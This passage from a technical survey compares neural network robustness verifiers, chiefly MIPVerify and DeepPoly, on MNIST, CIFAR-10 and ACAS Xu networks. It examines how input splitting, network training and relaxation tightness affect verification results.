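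A small box also helps because tighter ranges in the first layer lead to smaller triangles in the second. Bunel and colleagues saw this in 2017 on two control networks, a vehicle-collision network and an ACAS Xu network. They shrank the input region step by step around the point where the output is lowest and recomputed the lower bound each time. The bound rose as the region shrank, and it rose more when they rebuilt every triangle from new values of l and u than when they only narrowed the input ranges. The difference was larger on the deeper ACAS Xu network. Small regions therefore help on other kinds of networks too, but an image robustness query starts with one.

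### Splitting five inputs and splitting 784

A verifier can divide a large region into smaller ones. Halving the range of each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes, which is manageable. Halving the range of each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, boxes. For the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, the number exceeds 10⁹²⁴.

A verifier can halve the range of one input instead of all of them, and the choice of input can decide whether the split completes the proof. In the two-input example at epsilon = 1, the property requires y to be strictly above −2. Halving only the range of x₂ proves this, because the DeepPoly-style lower bounds on y are −1.73 on one half and −0.4 on the other. Halving only the range of x₁ narrowly fails, because the bounds are −2.0 and −1.67.

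When a network has many inputs, splitting the range of even a well-chosen one achieves little. The half-width r of a first-layer ReLU's input is a sum with one term per network input. If all n inputs contribute equally, halving the range of one reduces r by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% with five inputs and about 0.06% with 784. Real networks give some pixels more weight than others, so splitting the best pixel would reduce r by more, but one pixel seldom dominates a sum with hundreds of terms.

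Finding a good input to split also takes longer. In their later paper, Bunel and colleagues describe a method that tries splitting each input, computes a fast bound for each half, and keeps the split that helps most. The computation per decision grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. They note that splitting an input narrows its range and so tightens the bounds at every layer, whereas splitting a ReLU may not tighten the bounds at earlier layers. But they consider input splits too limiting on large networks, because a verifier that splits only inputs leaves all the unstable ReLUs unsplit.

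Splitting a ReLU, by contrast, removes that unit's entire triangle, however many pixels feed into it. Splitting every unstable ReLU would usually take too many linear programs, so a practical verifier has to choose a few. In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove that finding the two-way split that minimizes the error of the linear-programming relaxation is NP-hard. They choose a split by minimizing a worst-case estimate of that error.

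For these reasons, tools for image classifiers moved toward ReLU splits and toward bounds tight enough to need few splits of any kind. This doesn't show that a small box favors relaxation over search in general, because a small epsilon also shortens the search. If only k ReLUs are unstable, a complete verifier has at most 2ᵏ combinations to consider. At epsilon = 0.5 the example has two cases, and a MILP solver would need only one whole-number variable. Input splitting is the method that clearly loses from the change of benchmark. More inputs may also make the underlying problem harder, since all the solvers in the PCAMNIST tests of Bunel and colleagues slowed down similarly as the number of inputs grew.

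Complexity theory partly supports the argument from input dimension. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n ReLUs per hidden layer divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions on which it is linear. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that enumerating these regions is essentially the best possible general method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time. For fixed d and ℓ, enumeration takes time polynomial in n, so having few inputs helps. But for an ACAS Xu network, with 50 ReLUs per hidden layer, the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, regions. This is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of ReLU states, but still far too many for the bound to be a useful guarantee. With unlimited depth, verification is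 NP-hard even for networks with one input.

### Why a small epsilon guarantees nothing by itself

Whether a box is small depends on the weights. Change the first layer of the example to the following, and leave y = h₁ − h₂:

- h₁ = max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10.8)
- h₂ = max(0, 10x₁ − 10x₂ − 7.2)

Multiplying the weights by ten has undone the benefit of dividing epsilon by ten. Over the box with epsilon = 0.1 around (1, 0.2), the inputs to the two ReLUs now have the same ranges as before with epsilon = 1. Both ReLUs are unstable, the true minimum is −1.6, and the linear bounds give −2.2.

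Having many inputs can have a similar effect. Tang points out that the width of a ReLU's range depends on the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of a given Euclidean length, that sum is √d times as large when the weight is spread evenly over d inputs as when it falls on one. The factor is about 2.2 for five inputs and 28 for 784. Changing each of 784 pixels by at most 0.1 can therefore move a densely connected ReLU's input by as much as 2.8 in either direction if its weight vector has length 1.

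The rescaling also shows that restricting epsilon does not make verification easy in the worst case. Any hard query on a large box becomes an equally hard query on a small one if the first-layer weights grow to match, so the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues applies to small boxes too, unless something limits the weights. Relaxations have no general guarantee of accuracy either. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for a fixed input box and any chosen factor, some ReLU network makes the relaxed output range wider than the true one by that factor. The result holds even for relaxations that treat several ReLUs jointly, which are tighter than separate triangles.

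*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that bad cases remain even when random noise is added to every weight and constant, so they do not depend on an exact alignment of weights that no trained network would have. The proof turns a logic formula with m clauses of three terms each into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. Over the box where every input runs from 0 to 1, the network's maximum is (m − k)/3, where k is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with k = 0 from formulas in which k is at least a tenth of m. The difference between the maxima in these two cases grows with m, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) almost never changes the answer. So no complete verifier can run in expected polynomial time on every network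 perturbed in this way, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently.

The box in this proof is much larger than the one in a typical robustness query, since it would contain every possible image. Soltanalian also doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The number of ReLUs that are unstable around a real image in a trained network has to be measured.

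## MIPVerify's measurements: exact answers on image classifiers and what made them cheap

Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on networks with up to 107,496 ReLUs. One was an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained for certified robustness at epsilon = 0.1. Around a typical test image, MIPVerify proved all but about 121 of these ReLUs stable. This left the solver little to search, so it settled a query in 3.52 seconds on average.

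### How MIPVerify prepares a query

MIPVerify passes the mixed-integer program for each query to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Gurobi first lets the 0-or-1 variables d take any value between 0 and 1, which gives Ehlers's triangles. It searches over fixed values of d only if this relaxed problem doesn't settle the query. MIPVerify does most of its own work before this search, to reduce the number of these variables and shrink the triangles.

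MIPVerify keeps separate lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the input z of each ReLU. A cruder encoding uses a single number M and assumes only that z lies between −M and M. If z runs from −1 to 5, the largest vertical gap between the triangle and the ReLU is about 0.83 with separate bounds and 2.5 with M = 5. If z runs from 1 to 5, separate bounds show that the ReLU is always active and needs no d, which can't be determined from M = 5 alone.

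Tight bounds take time to compute, so MIPVerify tightens its bounds in stages. It starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only where a better bound could simplify the encoding. In the first layer it uses only interval arithmetic, which is already exact there because the pixels vary independently.

The earlier two-ReLU example at epsilon = 1 can be extended with a unit that computes max(0, y + 2). Intervals give y ≥ −2.8, so the new ReLU's input could be as low as −0.8 and the ReLU looks unstable. A linear program over the triangles gives y ≥ −1.96, so the input is at least 0.04 and the ReLU is stable. MIPVerify would stop there, since a tighter bound would not change the encoding.

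All these bounds apply only to the small box around one image. A verifier could instead compute l and u once, letting each pixel range from 0 to 1, and reuse them for the whole test set. This would save setup time, but the bounds would be much wider, so many more ReLUs would be classified as unstable.

MIPVerify also removes any label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other label, because the network cannot predict that label. For example, if the score for "7" is always at least 5 and the score for "1" never exceeds 3, the solver can ignore "1". On a network with the same architecture trained for epsilon = 0.2, this removed an average of 5.8 of the nine wrong labels per image. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, it removed about seven.

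Even with the best possible l and u, the triangle is not the tightest relaxation of a ReLU inside a network, because it depends only on z and not on the inputs that produced z. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the triangle allows y = 0.25, while the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph over the two inputs allows only y = 0. In the paper's experiments, adding constraints from this tighter relaxation cut Gurobi's solving time on MNIST queries by orders of magnitude. The fast incomplete verifier in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also uses a tighter single-ReLU relaxation, and it outperformed the best possible verifier limited to triangles. Better bounds could therefore help a complete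 solver more than they did in MIPVerify.

### What happened when the bounds got worse

To see which steps mattered, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran the 4,804-ReLU classifier at epsilon = 0.1. Without the restriction to the small input box, the average time per image rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds. With symmetric bounds, it rose to 4,598 seconds, about 1,300 times the original. Both changes loosen the bounds without altering the solver's search procedure, so the test is good evidence that tight bounds made these queries fast to solve. However, it covers only one network, which certified training had already made easy to bound.

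For more than 95% of images, the solver either proved this classifier robust or found an adversarial example without branching on any ReLU. The median number of search nodes, each of which requires solving a linear program, was 0, and the largest number for any image was 1,387.

MIPVerify's results also depended on the solver. With Cbc, an open-source alternative to Gurobi, it took 18.92 seconds per image and left about 0.5% of images unresolved. With GLPK, also open-source, it took 35.78 seconds per image and timed out on almost 4% of images. The GLPK run failed to prove robustness for 7.30% of the test set, more than the 5.82% left by Wong and Kolter's fast relaxation, even though MIPVerify is a complete method and the search on this network is nearly trivial.

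### An exact error rate, and what "exact" means

Using Gurobi, MIPVerify gave a definite answer for all 10,000 MNIST test images on this classifier. It found a misclassification or an adversarial example for 4.38% of them and proved the other 95.62% robust. Tjeng and colleagues describe this as the first exact adversarial error for an MNIST classifier at a fixed epsilon. Previously, the adversarial error was known only to lie between the 4.11% of images on which a PGD attack succeeded and the 5.82% that Wong and Kolter's relaxation could not prove robust.

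The experiments ran on eight virtual processors with 8 GB of memory, normally with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The table lists most of the networks. "Linear" and "semidefinite" refer to certified training, the first with a linear relaxation like Wong and Kolter's and the second with a different relaxation developed by Raghunathan's group.

| Dataset and network | Training | Epsilon | ReLUs | Mean seconds per image | Median nodes | 95th percentile of nodes |
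|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | linear | 0.1 | 4,804 | 3.52 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 135.74 | 0 | 3,529 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | linear | 0.1 | 48,064 | 46.33 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 3.69 | 0 | 3 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | semidefinite | 0.1 | 500 | 312.43 | 39 | 21,689 |
| MNIST, convolutional | linear | 0.4 | 4,804 | 5.07 | 1 | 320 |
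| CIFAR-10, convolutional | linear | 2/255 | 6,244 | 22.41 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | linear | 8/255 | 107,496 | 15.23 | 0 | 3 |

The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern as the easy MNIST ones. MIPVerify could not prove stability for about 371 of the 6,244 ReLUs in the smaller network and about 1,906 of the 107,496 (under 2%) in the larger one. Most images needed no branching on either network, but the hardest took 51,010 nodes on the smaller and 5,022 on the larger.

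These answers are exact only up to rounding error. MIPVerify treats a network's arithmetic as exact, but Gurobi and the network both round their calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, used the solver to find the worst-case image in the box, and changed its pixels by tiny random amounts. This produced images that the network misclassified when run, although MIPVerify had proved that none existed.

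Jia and Rinard had to search for images within about one ten-millionth of the point where the proof fails, so their attack casts little doubt on the 4.38% as an average over ordinary test images. It is a more serious problem for anyone relying on a proof about a single image that an adversary may have chosen.

### The same architecture after different training

The first two rows of the table give the most informative comparison in the MIPVerify paper, between two networks with the same layers and the same 4,804 ReLUs, both tested at epsilon = 0.1. After certified training, the average query took 3.52 seconds and involved about 121 unstable ReLUs. After adversarial training, it took 135.74 seconds, almost 39 times as long, and involved about 546. The adversarially trained network was slower even though its training included a penalty that pushes many weights toward zero, which makes verification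 easier.

Network size mattered much less. The large MNIST network has ten times as many ReLUs as the adversarially trained one, but its queries took a third of the time. The factor of 39 comes from only one network per training method, so it is not a general estimate. The direction of the effect does fit the geometry of the triangle, and Xiao and colleagues penalized unstable ReLUs during training for the same reason.

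Another experiment suggests that certified training fits a network closely to the epsilon in its training objective. Tjeng and colleagues kept the networks fixed, varied epsilon, and counted the ReLUs they could not prove stable. For the classifier trained at 0.1, the count rose sharply once epsilon passed 0.102. The count did not jump this way for the semidefinite-trained network or the small adversarially trained one. A benchmark that tests the first classifier at 0.1 therefore tests it just below the point where it becomes harder to verify.

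A larger epsilon also doesn't necessarily make a query harder if the network is retrained for it. Tjeng and colleagues trained the same architecture for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the average verification times were 7.32, 5.13 and 5.07 seconds. At 0.4, MIPVerify proved that about 4,353 of the 4,804 ReLUs were always active, so the network is close to linear over a very large box. But training for a larger epsilon reduces accuracy. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a smaller MNIST network with certified training at 0.4 misclassified 68% of unmodified digits, compared with 4% for the version trained at 0.1.

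### A network trained for a different relaxation

The slowest network to verify in the table is also one of the smallest, and it too had certified training. It has a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, and its average query took 312 seconds. MIPVerify found adversarial examples or misclassifications for 14.36% of the test images and timed out on another 16.45%, so it could not prove robustness for 30.81% in total.

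The network comes from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). Its training objective limits how fast the difference between two scores can change anywhere in the input space. The method computes this limit by letting every ReLU be on or off regardless of the image, then relaxing the resulting problem to a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. Training with this limit does not push ReLUs to stay on or stay off around a particular image, which probably explains why so many of them can switch there.

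Raghunathan's group and Wong's group exchanged networks with the same 500-unit design, and each tried its own bound on the other's network. At epsilon = 0.1, the linear bound left 26% of images unproved on the network trained for it and 99% on the network trained for the semidefinite bound. The semidefinite bound left 35% unproved on its own network and 93% on the other. PGD broke only 15% of images on one network and 22% on the other, so both networks were fairly robust, and the bounds were loose on networks not trained for them. Certified training evidently makes proofs easier with the relaxation used in training, but it may not help a different relaxation or a complete solver that starts from a different one.

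A new relaxation then outperformed the complete solver on this network. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) write each ReLU as three conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y(y − z) = 0. They replace the products with entries of a matrix and require only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. This couples the ReLUs together, whereas the triangles treat each one separately. The triangle is tighter for a single ReLU, but the new relaxation can be much tighter for many ReLUs together.

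On 1,000 random test images, this relaxation left 20% unproved, compared with about 30% for MIPVerify and 97% for the triangles alone. It took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, but MIPVerify also had up to 20 minutes per image on a somewhat larger machine. Raghunathan and colleagues estimate that 75% of the hidden units in this network can switch between on and off around a typical image, compared with 20% in the network trained for the linear bound.

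This case complicates the claim that certified training favored relaxations in general. On the semidefinite-trained network, the triangle relaxation did badly. Search succeeded on many of the images it had missed, and a tighter relaxation did even better. Even the cruder bound from the network's training objective succeeded on 372 images for which MIPVerify timed out.

Setting small weights to zero made verification much faster. Tjeng and colleagues zeroed the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's, then scaled up the rest to compensate. They expected this to shrink the program and reduce numerical trouble. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of images without a proof of robustness fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. The network itself was, if anything, slightly less robust, since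 the share of images that MIPVerify showed to be vulnerable rose from 14.36% to 15.03%.

### How much the search added

Tjeng and colleagues proved more images robust than the best earlier bound on every network that had one. This is partly because MIPVerify starts with the same linear program that the triangle-based verifiers solve or approximate, so with a good solver it should recover all their proofs and can only add to them. The size of the gain is therefore more informative. On the 4,804-ReLU classifier with certified training, Wong and Kolter's relaxation had already proved 94.18% of the test set robust, and MIPVerify added 1.44 percentage points, or 144 of the 10,000 images.

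The addition is much larger on networks without certified training. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports results from independent runs of the MIPVerify code on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. The solver had an hour per image on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The paper compares these results with those of the best possible triangle relaxation, with l and u for every ReLU computed by linear programming.

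| Training | Epsilon | Shown vulnerable by MIPVerify | Not proved robust by MIPVerify | Not proved robust by triangles alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% |
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% |

On the certified-trained network, MIPVerify settled every image, but search improved on the triangles by less than three percentage points. On the adversarially trained network, search added 27 points and still left 18% of the images unresolved. That network has only 200 ReLUs. (The same set of results includes a 500-ReLU network labeled as adversarially trained, but its test error and MIPVerify bounds match those of the semidefinite-trained network to the last digit, so the label is probably a mistake.)

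Adversarial training does not always produce such hard queries. The 400-ReLU network in the MIPVerify paper also had adversarial training, and its queries took only 3.69 seconds on average. Its training also penalized the size of the first layer's weights, which may account for some of the difference.

These results show that complete search is worth having, since it proves robustness for many images that the triangle relaxation misses, especially on networks that were not trained for verification. They also show that MIPVerify looked fast because most of the networks suited the bounds it starts from. This biased the benchmark. Certified training made the queries easy enough for a complete solver to finish, but it also removed most of the cases in which finishing would have shown an advantage over a relaxation. A researcher who compared verifiers only on networks trained this way would reasonably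 conclude that a fast relaxation gives nearly the same answers with far less computation.

That conclusion would be misleading for the small networks with ordinary training from the Fast-Lin work. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) compares lower bounds on the smallest label-changing distortion with the exact values that Reluplex found, averaged over 100 images with a random wrong label as the target. With two layers of 20 units, the best bound from a relaxation was 0.0319, or 41% of the true average of 0.0777. With three layers, the best bound was 0.0246, or 36% of the true average of 0.0682. MIPVerify computed exact values on the same networks two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

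For larger networks with ordinary training, nobody had exact values for comparison. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 units, Fast-Lin took about two seconds per image and proved robustness up to an average distortion of 0.0082. The best attack succeeded at an average distortion of 0.1303. The true average minimum could lie anywhere between these two values, which differ by a factor of 16. The linear-programming methods in the same comparison could not handle a network of that size.

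## DeepPoly's measurements: one relaxation on networks trained in three ways

DeepPoly, published in January 2019, was designed to compute tighter bounds than Fast-Lin without solving linear programs. Its developers ran it on networks with ordinary, adversarial and certified training, including one architecture trained all three ways. We can therefore see how much the training matters when the relaxation is fixed.

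### How DeepPoly computes its bounds

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives every unit a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier units, along with an interval from l to u that contains all the unit's values. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the slanted side of the triangle, and the lower bound is the line of slope 0 or 1 that leaves less area between the two bounds.

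The paper's running example shows why DeepPoly needs both kinds of bound. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂). A unit in the next layer computes s = a + b. Both a and b range from 0 to 2, so intervals alone give s ≤ 4. The linear upper bounds are a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding them cancels x₂ and gives s ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. DeepPoly substitutes backward to the inputs in this way for every unit that feeds a ReLU, then uses the resulting interval to relax that ReLU.

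DeepPoly compares two labels by treating the difference between their scores as one more unit. In the example, the scores are c + d + 1 and d, where c and d are outputs of later ReLUs. Interval bounds allow the first score to be as low as 1 and the second as high as 2, so they can't show which is larger. Substitution cancels d and leaves a difference of c + 1, which is at least 1.

DeepPoly keeps only one lower line because, with both, a sum of p unstable ReLUs would have 2^p possible lower bounds, and the number would grow again at each layer. Dropping a line makes the relaxation somewhat looser. For a ReLU whose input runs from −1 to 3, the triangle has an area of 1.5 and DeepPoly's shape has an area of 2. Singh, Gehr and colleagues had introduced DeepZ the year before in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. It uses a lower line parallel to the upper one, as Fast-Lin does, and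 its shape has an area of 3 for the same input range. DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's, and the two are equal only when u = −l.

In return, DeepPoly needs only matrix arithmetic, which it can do in parallel for all the units in a layer. For L layers of N units, the computation grows at worst as L²N³, compared with LN² for interval arithmetic. DeepPoly also rounds its bounds outward so that its proofs hold in floating-point arithmetic, a property that Jia and Rinard showed MIPVerify's proofs lack.

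### A steady lead on ordinary networks

The experiments covered 13 architectures with 610 to 88,500 hidden units. Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and dropped any that the network misclassified. The percentages are therefore shares of the correctly classified images, not certified accuracies, and each image counts for at least one percentage point.

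On the smallest MNIST network, DeepPoly proved more robustness properties than AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ, and was the fastest, with all four running on a single thread. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved exactly the same share, though DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster, and AI2 did much worse than either. The remaining tests compared DeepPoly only with DeepZ.

| Network | Hidden units | Epsilon | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
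|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine hidden layers | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, six hidden layers | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, nine hidden layers | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, seven hidden layers | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

The two MNIST networks had ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 networks probably did too, since ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which maintains the code, lists networks of these shapes as undefended. DeepPoly led by 20 to 23 points in every row and was several times faster than DeepZ on these fully connected networks. On the MNIST networks with 610 and 1,810 units, it left fewer ReLUs unstable than DeepZ.

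These boxes are very small. On CIFAR-10, an epsilon of 0.001 is about a quarter of one color level, so the original is the only image in the box that an ordinary 8-bit file can store. The proofs are still a fair test of the relaxation, but they don't rule out any attack that could be saved in such a file.

### One architecture, three kinds of training

Singh and colleagues trained one architecture, a convolutional network called ConvSmall, in three ways. It has 3,604 hidden units for MNIST and 4,852 for CIFAR-10. They trained one version normally, one adversarially with PGD, and one with DiffAI, a certified training method from Mirman, Gehr and Vechev's *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018).

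On both datasets, the verifiers proved the most images robust on the DiffAI version and the fewest on the ordinary one. At an epsilon of 0.12, the largest tested on MNIST, DeepPoly proved 70% of images robust on the DiffAI version. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab reports that a later verifier, PRIMA, proved 598 of 980 images robust (61%) on an ordinary ConvSmall at the same epsilon. PRIMA extends DeepPoly by bounding groups of ReLUs jointly, and it can pass part of the network to a MILP solver. DeepPoly alone should prove no more than PRIMA on the same images, so 61% is a rough ceiling for it on the ordinary version. The samples differ in size, but DeepPoly seems to have done better on the DiffAI network than the tighter PRIMA did on the ordinary one.

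Training could raise the proved share by making the network more robust or by making its bounds tighter. The PRIMA result partly separates these effects because it includes an upper limit of 746 on how many of the 980 images could be robust. About 24% of the images are therefore not robust, and another 15% remain undecided. Even a perfect verifier could not have proved those 24% robust, so the ordinary network's lower score is partly due to its lack of robustness.

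Adversarial training also made proofs possible at larger epsilons, but the available DeepZ results suggest it helped less than DiffAI. With DeepZ, Singh and colleagues had proved 95% of images robust at an epsilon of 0.04 on a fully connected MNIST network trained against PGD at 0.3, and the same percentage at 0.1 on the DiffAI-trained ConvSmall. The two networks have different architectures, so the comparison is rough.

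DeepPoly's largest leads came on two adversarially trained MNIST networks with smooth S-shaped activations instead of ReLUs. With sigmoid and an epsilon of 0.03, DeepPoly proved 80% of the robustness queries and DeepZ proved 23%. With tanh and an epsilon of 0.015, the figures were 94% and 1%. DeepPoly's advantage therefore did not depend on certified training, which, if anything, removed it.

### Why DeepZ sometimes won

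On the DiffAI version of the MNIST ConvSmall, DeepZ proved slightly more images than DeepPoly at every epsilon up to 0.10. At 0.12, DeepZ proved 53% and DeepPoly 70%. If this is the network on which DeepZ had proved 95% at 0.1, its rate fell by about 42 points when epsilon rose by 0.02. MIPVerify's developers saw a similarly sharp drop on their certified-trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, DeepZ proved slightly more images than DeepPoly at 0.008 and fewer at 0.012.

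A plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that DiffAI trained the network for the kind of relaxation DeepZ uses. Singh and colleagues describe DiffAI as training with zonotopes, the family of shapes that DeepZ uses. But DiffAI offers several relaxations. A follow-up paper, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019), describes its "hybrid zonotopes", which include plain intervals as a special case. It is unclear which setting produced the ConvSmall network.

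DeepZ can also beat DeepPoly without help from training, because a smaller area does not guarantee a better final bound. In the earlier example with y = h₁ − h₂ and epsilon = 1, DeepPoly gives the first ReLU a lower line of slope 1, which gives y ≥ −2.2. DeepZ's parallel line has slope 0.8, which gives y ≥ 0.1x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.84, or −2.04 at worst. DeepZ's bound is better even though its shape for that ReLU has an area of 2.56, compared with 1.6 for DeepPoly's. On ordinary networks, DeepPoly's average advantage is large enough to hide such cases. On a DiffAI network at small epsilon, both verifiers prove nearly everything, so a few such cases could decide which one proves more.

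### The largest networks all had certified training

The paper's results for its largest convolutional networks cover only versions trained with DiffAI.

| Network | Hidden units | Epsilon | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ seconds | DeepPoly seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 | 50 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 | 61 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 | 88 |
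| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 | 331 |

DeepPoly's lead of 20 points has shrunk to 7 at most, and it takes three to ten times as long as DeepZ, which makes better use of the many zeros in convolutional layers. Someone choosing a verifier from this table alone might reasonably pick DeepZ.

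Later tests suggest that the individual network mattered more than the choice between these two verifiers. In *Neural Network Robustness Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Singh and colleagues (2020) used a DiffAI-trained MNIST network also called ConvBig but with about 48,000 units. At an epsilon of 0.3, DeepPoly proved 441 of 487 images robust, or 91%, compared with 43% on the earlier ConvBig. Since the dataset, epsilon, verifier and training method are the same, the difference must come from the network's size, the details of its training, or both.

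Müller and colleagues also tested an 88,000-unit ConvSuper with ordinary training, which the DeepPoly paper had not done. At an epsilon of 8/255, or about 0.03, their verifier, which has the same precision as DeepPoly, proved 8,885 of 9,901 images robust. So DeepPoly's relaxation can prove robustness on a large network without certified training, at least at an epsilon a third as large as in the 2019 test.

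### What the evaluation left out

The DeepPoly paper does not compare DeepPoly with a complete verifier or test a control network. Singh and colleagues write that complete verifiers cannot handle more than a few hundred hidden units, and for MILP they cite the first version of the MIPVerify paper. The final version, published the same year as the DeepPoly paper, handled far larger networks, though mostly ones with certified training. Nobody ran MIPVerify on the nine-layer network in these tests, so it is unclear how many more images a complete search could have verified among the 31% that DeepPoly missed.

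The developers later combined their relaxations with a MILP solver into a complete verifier and ran it on ACAS Xu. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab lists average times between 1.1 and 111 seconds for the ten properties. Property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out, took 83 seconds. The relaxations were evidently useful on control networks, but these timings include search, so they don't measure how much the bounds alone would prove.

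One experiment in the DeepPoly paper does resemble a control problem, because its main input is a single number, the angle of rotation. Singh and colleagues asked whether a network would still recognize a particular handwritten 3 after any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees, with each pixel also allowed to change by 0.001. DeepPoly failed when it treated the whole range of angles as one region. Because there was only one angle to split, they could divide the range into 220 half-degree pieces and compute the pixel ranges for each piece from 300 smaller steps. DeepPoly then succeeded, and the proof took about eight minutes.

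### Would a better relaxation have closed the gap?

DeepPoly did better than DeepZ on ordinary networks. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Hadi Salman, Greg Yang and colleagues tested whether further refinements of the same kind would eventually catch up with complete verifiers, by computing the best result that any such refinement could achieve.

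"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" showed that Fast-Lin, DeepZ, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's method all belong to one family. Each method relaxes every ReLU separately, using only bounds on that ReLU's input. No method in the family can give tighter bounds than the best possible triangle relaxation, which computes each ReLU's lower and upper input bounds, l and u, by linear programming. The best dual bound is the same, so working with the dual problem doesn't help. This limit is the convex relaxation barrier in the paper's title.

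Computing it took more than 22 CPU-years in all. The table below adds Wong and Kolter's fast bound, and more values of epsilon, to the earlier comparison of triangles and MIPVerify on MNIST networks with 200 ReLUs. It shows the share of test images that the fast bound failed to prove robust, then how many percentage points the best triangle bound recovered and how many more MIPVerify added.

| Training | Epsilon | Not proved by the fast bound | Recovered by the best triangle bound | Further recovered by MIPVerify |
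|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 35.11% | 8.70 | 12.93 |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 75.85% | 10.15 | 17.03 |
| adversarial | 0.03 | 13.40% | 3.36 | 4.26 |
| adversarial | 0.05 | 33.09% | 9.80 | 11.91 |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 71.34% | 9.75 | 27.22 |
| certified | 0.1 | 18.32% | 1.08 | 2.79 |
| certified | 0.2 | 41.67% | 4.17 | 1.17 |
| certified | 0.3 | 66.85% | 6.68 | 0.32 |

With ordinary or adversarial training, MIPVerify added more than the best triangle bound had. DeepPoly was not part of this experiment, but the barrier applies to it. On the network trained with PGD at 0.1 and tested at 0.1, no choice of slopes would have let DeepPoly prove more than 38.41% of the test set. With certified training at 0.2 and 0.3, the best triangle bound added more than MIPVerify did. It came within 1.2 points of the exact answer, so search could add very little.

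Another experiment in the paper fits this pattern less well. It used ten images per dataset and a wider range of networks, and compared the largest epsilon at which the relaxations could prove robustness with the smallest at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, the PGD epsilon was between 1.5 and 5 times the proven one for ordinary and adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for certified training. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 times for all three kinds of training. PGD can miss the closest adversarial example, so these ratios may overstate how loose the relaxations are. Even so, certified training did not obviously make the bounds tighter on CIFAR-10.

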